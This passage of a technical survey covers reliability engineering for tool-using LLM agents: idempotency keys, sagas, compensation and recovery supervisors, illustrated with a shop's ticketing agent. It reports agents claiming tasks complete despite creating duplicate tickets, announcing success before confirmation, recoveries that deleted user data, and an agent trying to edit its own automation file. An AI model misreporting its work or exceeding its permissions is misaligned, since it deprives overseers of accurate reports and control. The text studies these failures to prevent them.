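| The agent decides what to do | 34% | 2.8 |
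| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys available, and the agent decides whether to use them | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys available, and software attaches any that are missing | 94% | 1.5 |

Across a wider set of faults, making keys available on every action lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of runs without a reminder from software. With delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from first attempts without a key. In two cases the agent changed the key on the retry, for instance by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code create the key.

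Automatic retries below the agent level, which many client libraries perform by default, lowered the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%, so the shop should check whether its ticketing library retries `create` requests automatically. Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had created a duplicate, so their reports would rarely alert anyone to the problem.

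Li simulated the services and chose the range of delays, so the exact percentages would differ elsewhere. The proof does not depend on the simulation or the chosen delays.

### Suppressing duplicates and finding out what happened

A key stops a repeated request from doing harm, but somebody still has to send that request or look up the outcome. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* separates these two tasks. The study tested software that carries out an agent's proposed actions, using three mechanisms:

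- **Ledger.** The software records each action outside the process before sending it, and marks it complete afterwards.
- **Idempotency.** The target system stores a key for each action and ignores repeats.
- **Reconciliation.** After a crash, the software looks in the target system to find out whether an unfinished action took effect.

The full version also checked authorisation and kept a tamper-evident log. The study compared it with three simpler versions and three versions that each lacked some of its parts. The inputs were 96 prerecorded model responses from 24 constructed cases. The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, with ten kinds of fault, including crashes at chosen points. A separate record in the target system showed what had happened. The counts below are for each platform.

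The simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, and the full version never did. Without reconciliation, the software still created no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the process crashed just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken effect. In the shop, there would be one ticket, but the customer would get no email until someone investigated.

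Removing the ledger and its related checks also caused no duplicates, but in 170 of 170 trials the action had taken effect and the software had no record of completing it. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version. The study removed four features at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered most.

A later set of trials with lost or delayed responses gave similar results. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and every repeat involved adding an alert or writing a ticket. No status change to a case was repeated, because the target allowed that change only from a particular earlier status and rejected the second attempt. Such a condition is a useful alternative when a system does not support keys, though it works better for changing existing records than for creating new ones.

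The full version was much slower, completing 42 actions a second on Linux compared with 319 for the simplest version, and 3 compared with 21 on Windows. Even 3 a second is about 260,000 a day, far more than the shop needs. Availability is a more serious problem, because the full version would not mark an action complete without a saved log entry. In a test with forced log-write failures, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

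The zeros are less impressive than the number of trials suggests, because the same researcher built the software and the target system, and the trials reuse only 24 cases. They are roughly what we would expect from the design. The study is more useful for showing what goes wrong when one part is missing.

Reconciliation also has to allow for an unknown outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts retrying blindly with leaving the outcome open until the service provides evidence. If the ticketing system is down, the shop's software should leave the complaint unfinished and check again later, or hand it to a member of staff.

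### Compensation and the saga pattern

A task may also need to reverse an action that worked as intended. Suppose the shop opens a ticket, reserves a replacement lamp and then finds that no courier will deliver to the address. The shop can release the reservation so that another customer can have the lamp. This is called compensation, a second action that offsets a completed one.

*Sagas* (1987), a database paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, introduced a way to organise such actions. The developer divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that workflow engines such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda support this pattern.

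| Step | Compensation | What compensation cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Close the ticket | Work that staff have already done on it |
| Reserve a lamp | Release the reservation | A sale lost while the lamp was unavailable |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |

For this reason, the shop should send the email last, after every step that might fail.

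Compensation alone does little for the original crash, because the restarted process has no record of 4812 and so opens 4813 without closing anything. A nightly job could search for tickets about the same email and close the extra one, leaving one open ticket if it finds both and the closing request succeeds. Until the job runs, the warehouse might send two lamps. The job should keep whichever ticket number the customer received, because if it closed 4813, the customer would have an email quoting a closed ticket.

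A compensating action is a tool call and can fail like any other. It may need permissions that the agent lacks, or its reply may get lost. It therefore needs its own key and its own entry in the record.

Other people and agents may also be working on the same data. If a staff member merged ticket 4812 into 4813 while the shop's software was closing 4813 as a duplicate, the customer would have no open ticket.

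Leaving the choice of compensation to the model is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that an agent told only to recover has to infer the right action and its inputs from the conversation. Each retry makes the conversation more complicated and a mistake more likely. If developers pair `open_ticket` with `close_ticket` in code and record the ticket number, the agent doesn't have to guess the action or its input.

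### Actions that cannot be undone

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which every tool works but the task still ends badly. An agent has €1,500 for a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel refunds its charge, but the flight is non-refundable, so no compensating action can recover the €900. The agent should have compared the prices before booking either one.

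They use cases like this to derive eight ways that actions on outside systems can leave a task in a wrong or unsafe state. The examples here are from the shop.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One lamp has two tickets |
| Missing effect | The shop assumes that a timed-out request worked and emails the customer, but no ticket exists |
| Compensation without evidence | The shop refunds a charge that never went through |
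| Leftover effect | The shop cancels a replacement, but the courier keeps the booking fee |
| Premature effect | An email promises a refund before the manager decides, and the manager refuses |
| Dependence on a cancelled action | One agent reserves a lamp, another promises it to the customer, and the first cancels the reservation |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents edit the same ticket from the same old version, and the later save wins |
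| Reaction from outside | The customer throws away the old lamp after an offer that the shop then withdraws |

The first three all start from a call with an unknown outcome. They correspond to the three things software can do before the outcome is known: try again, assume success or undo the action. Only the tool can provide a solution, such as a key or a way to look up the result. In the other five, the outcome of each call may be clear.

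Trofimov and Novikov also identify four limits on what software can guarantee when a tool offers nothing beyond the call itself:

- It cannot always settle an unknown outcome safely, as with the lost reply.
- It cannot generally repair a conflict between two irreversible actions whose order matters.
- It cannot reverse what an outsider did after seeing the first action.
- It cannot make several irreversible actions on different tools happen all together or not at all.

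The last limit applies to the shop whenever it charges a card and books a non-refundable courier for the same order. A crash between the two steps leaves only one done, and the software may be unable to complete the second or undo the first. The paper examined six recent systems for running agents and found that none covered all eight problems. It describes the four limits as consequences of its definitions and leaves formal proofs to future work.

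### What tools declare about themselves

The choice between a retry, a lookup and compensation depends on what each tool supports. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether it may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov collected these hints from 98,291 tools on 4,838 public servers in July 2026.

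About 74% of the tools had at least one hint, but one publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools and had filled in every hint on each of them. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint. The hints also lack the detail needed for recovery. One hint can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but there is no hint for an idempotency key, how to look up an earlier result, or which action reverses a call.

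Some tools support these features anyway and describe them in their documentation or list of inputs. A developer who connects an agent to a ticketing system therefore has to read about that system, then send the same request twice with the same key and check whether it creates only one ticket.

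## Supervisors that diagnose a failure and choose a repair

With an idempotency key and durable execution, the shop can restart a crashed run without opening a second ticket, but a restart does not remove the cause of a failure. Suppose the model requests `open_ticket` with an address that lacks a postcode, and the ticketing system rejects the request. A new process that replays the recorded request sends the same incomplete address and gets the same rejection.

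The right response to a failure depends on its cause. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) lists common tool errors with a suitable response to each. After a timeout or a server error, an agent should retry, waiting longer each time. It should correct the inputs if the tool reports a malformed request, and stop and tell someone if the tool reports an invalid password or a missing permission.

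A supervisor is software that monitors an agent, diagnoses its failures and chooses how to repair them. Guardrails and AutoGen have only parts of one. Guardrails tries to repair invalid output with a reask, but it does not work out why the output was wrong. AutoGen reports that a group chat has failed but leaves the response to the application.

### From a failure to a repair

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, by Rahul Suresh Babu and Adarsh Agrawal, sets out the whole process. "Self-healing" here means recovery from a fixed list of failures with a fixed list of repairs. Suppose the shop's agent checks whether a replacement lamp is in stock:

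1. The orchestrator runs the stock check and records the result, a count dated last week.
2. It looks for signs of failure, such as an error message, a missing field or, in this case, an old date.
3. It assigns the failure to a class, here stale information.
4. It chooses the cheapest repair that suits the class and fits the remaining budget, such as fetching the count again.
5. It verifies the result and deducts the attempt from the budget, whether or not the repair worked.

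In the paper's notation, the repair is *R* = π(*S*, *x*, *C*, *B*), where *S* is the state of the task, *x* the sign of failure, *C* the inferred class and *B* the remaining budget. The sign and the class are separate because the orchestrator observes the sign but has to infer the class, and may infer it incorrectly.

The budget sets separate limits on retries, new plans, substitute tools, stronger models, time and cost. When the budget runs out, the orchestrator returns a partial answer with a warning if that is safe. Otherwise it stops or hands the task to a person.

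| Failure class | Example in the shop | Repairs | When to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable tool | The ticketing system times out | Retry with growing delays, use an equivalent tool, or plan around it | Timeouts continue and there is no substitute |
| Invalid inputs | The address lacks a postcode | Correct the inputs or have the model rewrite the call | The tool keeps rejecting the call |
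| Malformed or incomplete output | An order record arrives without its date | Request it again or use another tool | The output is still invalid |
| Wrong tool | The agent searches old tickets when it should open one | Plan the step again with fewer tools to choose from | The agent keeps choosing badly |
| Stale or insufficient information | The stock count is a week old | Fetch it again or try another source | The information is still out of date |
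| Contradictory information | Two systems give different addresses | Check an independent source or ask the customer | The budget runs out before the conflict is settled |
| Failed verification | The reply promises a refund that no policy supports | Look for evidence and rewrite the reply | The reply keeps failing |
| Loop | The agent repeats the same search | Stop, then resume from a checkpoint or hand over | The budget runs out |

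### How much the diagnosis adds

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested this design on 100 invented tasks with simulated tools. They injected seven kinds of fault at six rates, from zero to a 50% chance at each eligible tool step, and compared five methods over 9,000 runs. One method, a ReAct-style loop, imitates a common agent design in which the model reasons before each action.

| Method | Success, all levels | Success, two highest levels | Average calls per task |
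|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow without recovery | 70.1% | 49.3% | 1.61 |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 2.24 |
| ReAct-style loop | 94.1% | 85.7% | 3.63 |
| Replanning the whole task | 93.8% | 85.2% | 3.63 |
| Matched repairs | 98.8% | 97.3% | 3.25 |

Retries account for most of the improvement over the fixed workflow. Matched repairs add another 4.3 points but require 45% more calls. In a separate comparison, removing the classifier lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, so the gain comes from matching the repair to the failure.

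Diagnosis helped most when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, matched repairs reached 94.0%, replanning 88.2% and retries 85.3%. With five attempts, all three exceeded 99%. Five plain retries did as well as three matched repairs, so a team that can tolerate the delay may not need a classifier for faults like these.

The benchmark probably favoured retries because it drew faults afresh for each attempt, so even stale data could clear on a second try. None of the seven faults was a withdrawn permission, which no retry would fix and which is the clearest case for a diagnosis. The random draw also depended partly on the method, so the methods did not face exactly the same faults.

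Suresh Babu and Agrawal also had tools return plausible but wrong answers. Methods without a verifier passed on an undetected error in 13% to 18% of runs, while the orchestrator with a verifier never did. That verifier used the benchmark's own criteria for success. The shop has no such criteria for a customer's complaint, so its verifier would miss some errors.

In a small test where a live model chose the tools, retries, replanning and matched repairs succeeded in every run (90 in total). The tasks were too easy to show a difference between the methods.

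### Rerouting around a broken tool

A supervisor can sometimes choose a repair without calling a model. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) represents tools as points in a network, with a weight on each connection. Its Self-Healing Router picks tools by using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, to find the path with the lowest total weight. For a refund, that path might run through the customer database, Stripe and an email service, with a total weight of 4. If Stripe and the email service both fail, the router sets the weights of their connections to infinity and searches again. It finds a path that uses Razorpay (another payment company) and a text message, with a total weight of 6. The router calls a model only if no path remains.

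Bholani compared this with a ReAct agent and a fixed workflow that had a prepared fallback for each single failure. The 19 scenarios covered customer support, travel booking and content moderation.

| Method | Correct | Model calls | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Healing Router | 19 of 19 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct agent | 19 of 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow | 16 of 19 | 0 | 3 |

The workflow failed silently only when several tools broke together. In one case, a customer received a refund but no notice of it, because email and text messages were both down. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many to prepare for by hand, but the router handles them all with the same search.

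Most of the reduction in model calls comes from no longer using a model to choose routine steps, rather than from how failures are handled. ReAct used between four and six calls per scenario when nothing was broken. At those rates, it would have used 94 calls across the 19 scenarios even if there had been no faults. When only Stripe failed, ReAct needed one extra call.

Bholani simulated both the tools and the model, and assumed that the monitors that detect failures are never wrong. The monitors' priorities could also cause problems. In one example, a customer requests a $15,000 refund while Stripe is down. The risk monitor's signal has a priority of 0.95 and would normally stop the refund for review, but the outage signal takes precedence with a priority of 0.99. The router then looks for another payment company. Unless the risk check runs again before the payment, a large refund could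 go through without review during an outage.

The published pseudocode restarts the search from the failed tool, whose connections now all have infinite weight, so it would never find a path. The search should start from the last tool that worked.

### Tracing a refusal back to the plan

A failure at one step can result from a mistake at an earlier one. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 types of exception, from ambiguous goals to misread buttons. Its system, also called SHIELDA, has 48 patterns for handling them. Each pattern combines an immediate response, a decision about how to proceed (continue, skip the step or abort), and a way to restore the earlier state if necessary. For a failed tool call, the pattern is to retry with increasing delays, then continue without restoring the earlier state.

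The SHIELDA paper demonstrates its method on AutoPR, an agent that proposes code changes on GitHub. A user asked AutoPR to add a reviewer to a proposed change and note the request in a file. The agent planned to edit the file that controls its own automation, and GitHub refused the change because the agent lacked permission. Retries would have failed the same way. SHIELDA's method is to take the file name from the error message and search backwards through the logs for it, which leads to the original plan. The agent then received a new prompt forbidding changes to the folder containing that file, and it made a plan that GitHub accepted.

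This respects the refusal. The missing permission may be deliberate, and a supervisor that looked for another way to make the same change could bypass a security rule.

The demonstration is a single case that the researchers designed to fail, and they did SHIELDA's log analysis by hand. They count the result as a success, but the user never became a reviewer. The agent created a text file mentioning the user and wrote in another file that it had requested a review. It should have reported that the account did not exist. The repair removed the permission error without completing the task, and a verifier that checked only for errors would have passed it.

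### Training a model on recoveries

PALADIN trains the model itself to choose a repair. Vuddanti and colleagues had GPT-5 write recoveries for runs with injected tool failures. They then trained four open-weight models on more than 50,000 examples, about a fifth of which were runs without failures. When a trained model meets an error, the software also finds the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and supplies the repair that goes with it.

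With Gemma 3 12B, the untrained version recovered from 23.8% of failures and PALADIN from 89.7%. Without the lookup, PALADIN recovered from 61.4%. A comparison system without the training reached 76.3%. It had a second model criticise each call and could often consult a list of prepared repairs. A good list of repairs may therefore help at least as much as the training, and a shop can write and correct one much more easily.

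GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-5. The evidence on unfamiliar errors is also hard to interpret, because the reported recovery rates match those from the main benchmark to the first decimal place for all four models.

### Repairs proposed from logs

Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a supervisor that reviews up to a day of an agent's logs and labels each entry with an emotion and a severity score. A failed call with a long delay, for example, might be labeled as strong "frustration". VIGIL then proposes changes to the agent's prompt and code but doesn't apply them to the running agent.

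Cruz tested VIGIL on one synthetic agent that set reminders. The agent announced success as soon as it requested a reminder, without waiting for confirmation. The shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it emailed a customer before the ticket existed. VIGIL proposed code that waits for a receipt. With the changes applied, premature success messages fell from 12 of 12 to 0 of 12.

This repair is useful, but VIGIL's code already contained it as a remedy for agents that fail to wait for receipts. The average delay also fell from 97 seconds to 8. That is harder to explain, because waiting for confirmation does not make a reminder service faster. The original logs mixed local and universal time, so some of the 97 seconds may have been a measurement error.

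VIGIL's own diagnostic tool also failed during the test. VIGIL correctly identified the conflicting inputs in its code and suggested a fix, which someone applied by hand. Cruz nevertheless concludes that "no special cases or external interventions were required".

### How reliable a model's diagnosis is

A supervisor can read many causes directly from an error code, but finding the original mistake in a long run is much harder. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. A diagnosis can name the right agent but the wrong step, so researchers score the two separately.

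Models do badly at this when they just read the record and answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which found the right step in only 2% to 4% of cases. Giving GPT-4o the correct solution to the task did not help. A more structured method, AgentScope, raised the figure to between 28% and 31%. Newer models may do better. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes another approach, AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and checks each step against them before making a judgement.

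Asking an agent to reflect on its own failure is no substitute for a supervisor. Kaynar and colleagues cite a ReliabilityBench result in which a self-reflecting agent handled combined faults less well than a plain ReAct agent.

A repair chosen from a wrong diagnosis can work less often than a plain retry. Suppose the chosen repair works 95% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 20% after a wrong one, while a retry works 60% of the time. If the diagnosis is correct with probability *q*, the repair succeeds with probability 0.95*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.6 only if *q* is above about 53%.

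Some designs therefore limit what a diagnosis can trigger. *ResonAct* (2026) treats a model's diagnosis as an interpretation of the evidence and can use ordinary code to map recognised failures to a fixed set of actions. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a model may diagnose the failure, but the response follows a set order of retrying, patching and replanning. It also surveyed 70 agent systems and found that those built around a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts.

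### Repairs that cause new damage

Agents often do harm while trying to recover. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied agents that write blocks of code that make several changes to outside systems. When a block fails partway through, some changes have already taken effect, and the agent rewrites the block and continues. In 30 of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the recovery did harm that was still uncorrected when the run ended. Adjusting for how the cases were sampled gives an estimated rate of 24.6%.

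Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an earlier change. The rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Duplicate detection cannot prevent a new mistake, because there is no earlier request to match. A duplicate-detection rule that compared the content of each call would have caught every harmful change in about half of the 30 cases, but in 30 runs it would also have matched changes that the task required. In the shop, for example, it might reject the second of two identical lamps that a customer needs.

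A repair that helps on average can still do harm in particular cases. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) paused agents partway through a task and continued each run twice, once with refreshed information and once without. The refresh rescued some runs and caused others to fail. Gupta's recovery advice also made one model do worse.

Rerouting a payment can duplicate it. Bholani's router treats a timeout as a failure, so if Stripe pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the router may send a second refund through Razorpay. An idempotency key would not help, because Razorpay has no record of the key that Stripe received. SHIELDA's standard retry may similarly produce duplicates when a tool creates something new.

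A supervisor should follow the rule in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and retry a call only if there is evidence that it did not run, if repeating it is harmless, or if the receiver removes duplicates. It should apply the same test before switching to another provider, and require evidence from the original one. Suresh Babu and Agrawal recommend stronger verification and possibly human confirmation for purchases and other irreversible actions, but leave experiments on such tools to future work.

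### Who checks the supervisor

A supervisor can itself crash or misclassify a failure. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong classification could undermine SHIELDA's entire recovery. SHIELDA sends exceptions it cannot classify to a person or a backup system, but this does not catch exceptions it confidently misclassifies. *ResonAct* switches to its fixed rules if the model that chooses repairs is unavailable or produces no answer.

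*Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run code written by a model, limits recovery in several ways. Its supervisor restarts only the agent that crashed, from saved state. After repeated crashes, the delay between restarts grows to as much as an hour. A model may repair code that keeps producing errors, but if the code does not compile, the system reports it to the user instead of restarting the agent.

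The shop's supervisor would also need to save its retry count outside its process. Otherwise, each crash would reset the count, and a limit of three retries could become six or nine. The supervisor might also report a failed repair as successful, so the shop's nightly search for duplicate tickets should run separately from it and also look for complaints that have no ticket.
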